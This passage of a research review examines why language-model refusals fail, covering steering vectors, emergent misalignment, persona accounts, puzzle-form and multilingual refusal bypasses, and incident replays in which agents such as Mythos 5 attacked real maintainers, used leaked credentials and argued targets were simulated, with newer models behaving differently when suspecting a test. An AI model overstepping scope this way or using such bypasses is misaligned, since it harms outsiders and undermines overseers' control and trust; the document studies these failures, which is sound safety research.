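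Both vectors had the intended effect. The compliance vector reduced a Gemma model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON in Llama 2's answers from 61% to 74%. But the compliance vector also raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's rate from zero to 11.5%. When an automated attacker rewrote the requests, its success rate against Llama 2 rose from 77% to 95% with the compliance vector and to about 89% with the JSON vector.

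The compliance result is unsurprising, because the vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. Steering along it could equally be described as weakening control or strengthening the drive to comply. The JSON result is more informative, because the format has nothing to do with harm.

Xiong and colleagues offer two explanations. Steering changed the models' predictions most at the first few tokens of a reply, where a refusal normally begins. An answer that opens with a JSON bracket can't also open with "I'm sorry", so the vector may work much like forcing the first words, which would be a control failure.

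Steering also moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones, which would be closer to cue failure. In a two-dimensional map of one late layer, 58% of the harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under the JSON vector, but the mapping method distorts distances, so the exact share means little. Asking for JSON in the prompt without steering would help distinguish between the explanations. If refusal fell just as much, the format itself would be the likely cause.

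### A vector for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction in models' activations that represents pain, including grief and humiliation. They averaged each model's activations on sentences describing painful situations and subtracted the average for controls such as fear or anger. They found such a direction in all 25 models they tested. The finding doesn't establish that the models feel pain.

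Steered Qwen models then chose between two buttons. The table shows how often a 32-billion-parameter model chose the first option under steering vectors of equal size.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out a harmful request or decline | 9% | 41% | 34% | 58% | 60% |
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
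| Delete its own parameters or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Send a false answer or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Random vectors account for much of the rise in the first row. With two buttons, noise alone would push every rate towards 50%, and choices made by small margins would shift first. The random results fit this pattern, and random steering left the model's score on factual questions almost unchanged (138 correct out of 200, compared with 137). This is another sign that untargeted disturbance can weaken refusal before it weakens knowledge. However, the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on 1,684 examples to stop it from denying inner states, which may have already weakened its refusals.

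Noise cannot explain a rate of 94%, so the pain vector must have a more specific effect. A drive to escape pain is an unlikely explanation, because the model chose to delete the photos 75% of the time when the button came with no promise of relief, but only 55% of the time when it did.

A drive to do harm is also a poor explanation. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked the steered model which button was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. The vector seems to make the model more likely to name the harmful option whichever question it is asked, perhaps because that option's description is closer to pain.

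A general loss of control is not a good explanation either, since false answers did not become more common. Neither a fall in control nor a rise in drive describes this result well. The effect also depends on the strength used. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on the position of the buttons.

### Emergent misalignment

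In most of the failures described so far, a model did something harmful that it was asked or invited to do. Emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in narrow training spreads to unrelated subjects, can occur without such a request.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to a set of open questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for the same kind of code for a computer security class, and the training did not produce this effect.

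*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later studies in which training on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport also produced emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The paper reports that steering can produce it too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

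Other researchers find the effect less reliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early mostly avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points to evidence that the measured rate changes substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that a single rate doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

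*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) looked for the cause by using sparse autoencoders to compare the model's activations before and after the harmful training. Several features associated with characters had become more active, and one, which the paper called a "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

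### Safety as a learned character

These features suggest that a model may instead behave safely because of the character it enacts. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A harmful answer would then be out of character, and the model would need no separate mechanism to suppress it. On this account, a model that misbehaves after further training has switched to another character rather than lost a restraint.

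A simple calculation shows how this could explain emergent misalignment. It is an illustration and comes from no published study. Suppose training makes a model favour whichever character best explains the examples:

new odds = old odds × (P(example | malicious) / P(example | conscientious))^n

Suppose the odds of a malicious character start at 1 to 1,000, and such a character is ten times as likely as a benign one to write insecure code unasked. After three examples of this the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code for a course, both characters are equally likely to write it, so the odds don't change. This matches the control experiment by Betley and colleagues. The reasoning resembles the latent cause theory of extinction, with characters in place of hidden causes.

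Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant in the activations of three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as a lawyer, a jester or a ghost, and recorded its activations while it answered 240 questions. The axis is then

Assistant Axis = (average activations as the Assistant) − (average activations in other roles)

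Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the Assistant's end of an axis in the models' activations, and roles such as ghost and hermit lie near the other end. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to identify as someone else. In long conversations with distressed users, or about the model's own nature, the activations sometimes drifted away from the Assistant, and harmful or bizarre replies became more likely. Keeping the activations within a normal range along the axis reduced such replies without making the models less capable. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

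*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) describes an attack that looks like a deliberate change of character. The attack fine-tunes GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples in which the model takes the name AOA, for "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and carries out only harmless requests. After this training, the rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 87.3%. But the examples also taught the model to begin by agreeing, which could stop it from refusing without any change of character.

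### What each account predicts

The two accounts make different predictions about how a model will behave once its safety fails.

| Question | A restraint has been lifted | The character has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Which behaviour appears? | What the base model did | Whatever suits the new character |
| Is the model hostile to users who ask for nothing harmful? | No more than the base model was | Possibly much more |
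| Does the reason given for a bad example matter? | Little | A great deal |

Emergent misalignment fits the second column better. Betley and colleagues found that their models behaved differently from jailbroken ones, which simply accept harmful requests, and that the reason given for the insecure code mattered a great deal. Orgad and colleagues found that deleting the parameters behind narrow bad advice reduces emergent misalignment. This fits either account, since a released tendency and a new character would both depend on some of the model's parameters.

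Comparisons with the base model are less decisive. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misaligned models' scores usually differed from the base model's, which is evidence against the idea that bad training simply returns a model to its earlier behaviour. But they also found signs that the two sets of scores were correlated across questions, and the base model's activations helped to predict how well a model would behave on each question after the bad training. The base model may therefore still influence how the misaligned model behaves.

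The comparison is also hard to make fairly, because a base model's rate of hostility depends on the prompt. It continues a villain's speech as readily as a doctor's. The Assistant Axis seems to predate post-training, since in base models it already promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. A hostile character could also come from pretraining. Its later appearance would then be a re-emergence, even if the base model rarely showed it in answer to ordinary questions.

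The effects of harmless fine-tuning fit the first column better. The models studied by Cao and colleagues still separated harmful from harmless requests but complied with more of the harmful ones, and explaining this doesn't require a hostile character. A more obliging character could also explain it, but an account is hard to refute if a different character can be proposed for every result. The Assistant Axis offers an independent check. If harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal without moving the model along the axis, a change of character is an unlikely cause.

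Both accounts can also be true. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the theory, describes post-training as promoting the Assistant's helpful responses and "suppressing" its harmful ones. Restraint can be one of a character's traits, just as a patient person may still have to hold back an angry reply.

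## Unfamiliar inputs, long tasks and the gap between knowing and doing

Refusal can fail when a request comes in an unusual form, in another language or as a new kind of task, even if nobody has changed the model's parameters or interfered with its activations. Reading the activations can help show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and complied anyway.

### Requests in an unusual form

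In the models Frank studied, refusal begins when the middle layers detect a sensitive topic and a gate head passes the signal on. He rewrote sensitive requests in an unusual form that the models could still work out. All three models he tested treated these requests as puzzles and started solving them instead of refusing.

The detection signal fell by 88% in Phi-4-mini and by 70% in Gemma-2-2B, and in Qwen3-8B it was lower at the gate than for harmless requests (5.1 compared with 7.3). The gate head in Phi-4-mini contributed 78% less to refusal than it did for the plain request. Many layers later, the signal in Phi-4-mini rose slightly above the level for harmless requests, so the network had begun to represent the harmful content. The gate could not use this later signal, because later layers cannot send information back to earlier ones.

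This is a cue failure, because the sign of harm was missing at the point where control depends on it. Frank calls it a "binding failure, not a recognition failure" in his main text because the model eventually understands the content, but in his appendix he places the fault in detection. The evidence of late understanding is also weaker in Qwen3-8B, where the rewritten requests scored about 48 in the last layer and harmless ones about 110.

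Frank also copied the gate head's activation from the plain request into the run with the rewritten request. Phi-4-mini had refused none of the eight rewritten requests, but it now refused six, so the later steps of refusal still worked. The same repair restored no refusals in Qwen3-8B, where the gate head contributes less. Strengthening the detection signal didn't help Qwen either. Frank argues that there was no signal to strengthen, but his method adds a fixed vector, which should create a signal where there is none. The dose may have been too small, since he stopped at 20 and it had taken 50 to make Qwen refuse most questions about internal party politics.

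When a model writes out its solution, it then processes the harmful words in plain form, so the gate has a second opportunity to respond. The measurements of the gate come from the end of the prompt, so they don't show whether it does.

### Harm recognised in every language but not always refused

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. They translated 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart, into six languages and calculated a harm direction for each language.

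In the middle of the network these directions nearly coincided, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal came mostly in the last layers and was almost at a right angle to the harm direction. Such a model can detect harm in every language and still refuse in only some of them. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap in refusals between languages does not come from a failure to detect harm, which would make it a control failure.

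Their steering experiment shows how the two stages are connected. When they added the harm direction once, its effect faded within about two layers. When they added it again for every token of the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. With a random vector of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests. Refusal in this model therefore seems to need a harm signal that persists throughout the reply.

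Kompella and Mahajan also found that attention in the last layer of Sarvam-30B inhibits refusal. Halving its strength restored refusal for 54% of the harmful requests that the model had answered, and raised perplexity by only 9%. Doubling the component that favours refusal did more damage, as it more than doubled perplexity and garbled the replies.

The case for control failure is good but incomplete, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors it compares. The harm direction had a length of 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and probes were about seven percentage points more accurate at detecting harm in English. In the threshold model, cutting the harm signal h by a third would lower refusal of harmful requests from 97.7% to about 75%. The numbers in that model are invented, but the drop is about as large as a real gap that Kompella and Mahajan measured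 in a second language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 7% of harmful requests in English and 28% in Indian languages. A better test would lengthen the harm signal in the weaker languages to match its length in English. If this closed the gap, it would show that the signal had been too weak in those languages.

The late layers may also treat languages differently. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 "experts", which are separate sub-networks. Of the ten experts most linked to harm in English, each Indian language shared five to seven in the middle of the network but at most two in the last layer. Refusals learned mainly in English might depend on experts that other languages hardly use. But the model reasons mostly in English whatever the language of the request, so it is unclear why the request's language should still matter in the late layers.

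### From chat to agent work

An extinguished fear often returns in a new place, so refusals learned in chat may not carry over to other settings. An important test is AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a payment system. The model operates these tools by writing commands called tool calls.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) compared chat and agent settings using the same model and harmful requests. In the chat version, the prompt contained only the request and the model's default instructions. The agent version added a role description, instructions for using tools and a list of the tools available. The model refused 58% of the time in chat and 3% of the time in the agent version.

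Other experiments had similar results. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), models refused 44 to 76% of harmful chat prompts but often accepted the same requests when tools were available. A weaker refusal signal explained only part of the difference. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that access to tools led to more violations, even for prompts that the models always refused in text. Some agents took harmful actions while their language stayed within the rules. The paper attributes this to separate pathways for language and action. But the same network also writes tool calls as text, so showing that the pathways are separate would require evidence from inside the model.

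Renewal is one possible explanation, since developers train refusal mostly in chat. Another is that a tool call has a fixed format and cannot open with an apology, like the JSON answers that weakened refusal in the steering experiments. A third is that training agents to finish tasks strengthens their tendency to comply. These explanations suggest different remedies. In animals, extinction in several places weakens renewal, so if the problem resembles renewal, training refusal in many kinds of agent task should also improve refusal in kinds left out of the training.

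### An attack that the model itself called harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to find hidden data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs, out of 43 attempts, to its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst one, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. According to AISI (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

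Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run from just before the model submitted the code. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. Mythos 5 was working from a summary of its earlier progress, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

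After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 additions, it still continued to attack or prepare to attack in every run. When the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked or prepared to attack in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people.

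The gap between answers and actions resembles the case of EVR, who could explain the consequences of social behaviour but didn't act on that knowledge. An agent that attacks whatever it can reach also resembles utilisation behaviour. But a correct answer to a question doesn't show that the model recognised the harm while it was working, because the question draws attention to it. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The other runs may have been cue failures. The gap also depended on the question, and only three models showed a clear one when Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether the attack would do harm.

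### Belief, drive or lost restraint

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents. Its models had been told during hacking exercises that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database.

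Throughout that task, Mythos 5 mostly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation. If it was sincere, it saw no reason to hold back, so its actions were not a failure of self-control.

Mythos 5's evidence for the simulation was poor, however. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the task, the model had judged about 1% of them to be real. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a program, though many human programmers keep such files.

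The model's stated belief also had surprisingly little influence on its actions. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to the plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of runs. This is the best evidence for knowing without doing, because the model recognised the possibility in its own reasoning, without being asked.

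The model showed restraint again when the cue was unmistakable. After Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never tried to upload the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. This suggests that it had not lost its restraint altogether.

The third explanation is an overly strong drive to finish the task. It accounts for why the arguments always favoured continuing. It also fits the replays of another incident, in which an internal Anthropic model had attacked unrelated systems after its assigned target went offline. When new instructions allowed the model to give up without a penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of finding the target gone. The attacks therefore seem to have come from pressure to complete the exercise.

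The source of such a drive is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its work, whether or not the conclusions are true. Anthropic looked for this in its training records and found examples of biased reasoning, but these did not become more common as training went on, and it found no single root cause.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently in a third incident. It recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, further proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share of runs in which the model touched the system from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. This looks like a cue failure, because the model had no clear sign that it lacked permission, and control worked once it had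 one.

For Mythos 5, a raised drive fits the evidence better than release, since nobody had damaged a mechanism that once restrained it. But the drive seems to have both overpowered control and led the model to explain away the signs of harm, whereas the threshold model treats the detected harm h and the drive d as independent. If so, a strong drive could still be the underlying cause when a model fails to recognise harm. Poor transfer may also have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

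### Fewer attacks by some newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason given when it did not. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
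| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that OpenAI's newer models attacked more. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it ran into obstacles, so a more capable model with the same restraint might have succeeded.

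The improvement at Anthropic is hard to interpret because the newer models were also better at recognising when their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in 2% of runs, and its successors did so far more often. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test of its conduct may behave worse in ordinary use. Suspecting that the surroundings are simulated can instead make a model behave worse in the test, because it has a reason to think an attack is harmless. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

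### Does a long task exhaust control?

Many people believe that self-control runs out with use, an idea psychologists call ego depletion. In a 1998 experiment, Baumeister and colleagues told hungry students to eat radishes but not the chocolate biscuits beside them. These students gave up on unsolvable puzzles sooner than students who were allowed to eat the biscuits.

Large replications have not supported ego depletion. In 2016 Hagger and colleagues combined results from 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 people and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. In 2021 Vohs and colleagues found an effect of 0.06 across 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people. These experiments used short tasks, so they don't rule out the effects of a long working day. But they make ego depletion a poor basis for predictions about language models, which don't tire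 anyway.

Control can still weaken as a task goes on. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when one turn came in between, and 40% when three did. Exhaustion seems unlikely to explain the drop, since three turns add little to a task of nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent actions outweigh the instruction.

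Mythos 5's answers about harm changed over the same task in a way that fatigue wouldn't explain. Soon after it settled on its plan, the model acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in about 88% of its answers. This share fell to between 5 and 25%, then to almost zero after the program replaced the earlier text with a summary. It rose again to about 40% after a second summary, so the difference must have come from what the model was reading.

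Long written reasoning doesn't have one consistent effect on refusal either. It helped restore refusals in the DeepSeek model described earlier, but GPT-OSS often answered harmful requests when its reasoning included a justification for doing so. Järviniemi and colleagues ran nearly all their models at the highest reasoning setting, and Mythos 5 often used the extra reasoning to argue that its target was simulated. In these cases the content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. To test the effect of load itself, researchers would have to keep the harmful request the same and vary only the amount of harmless work before it.
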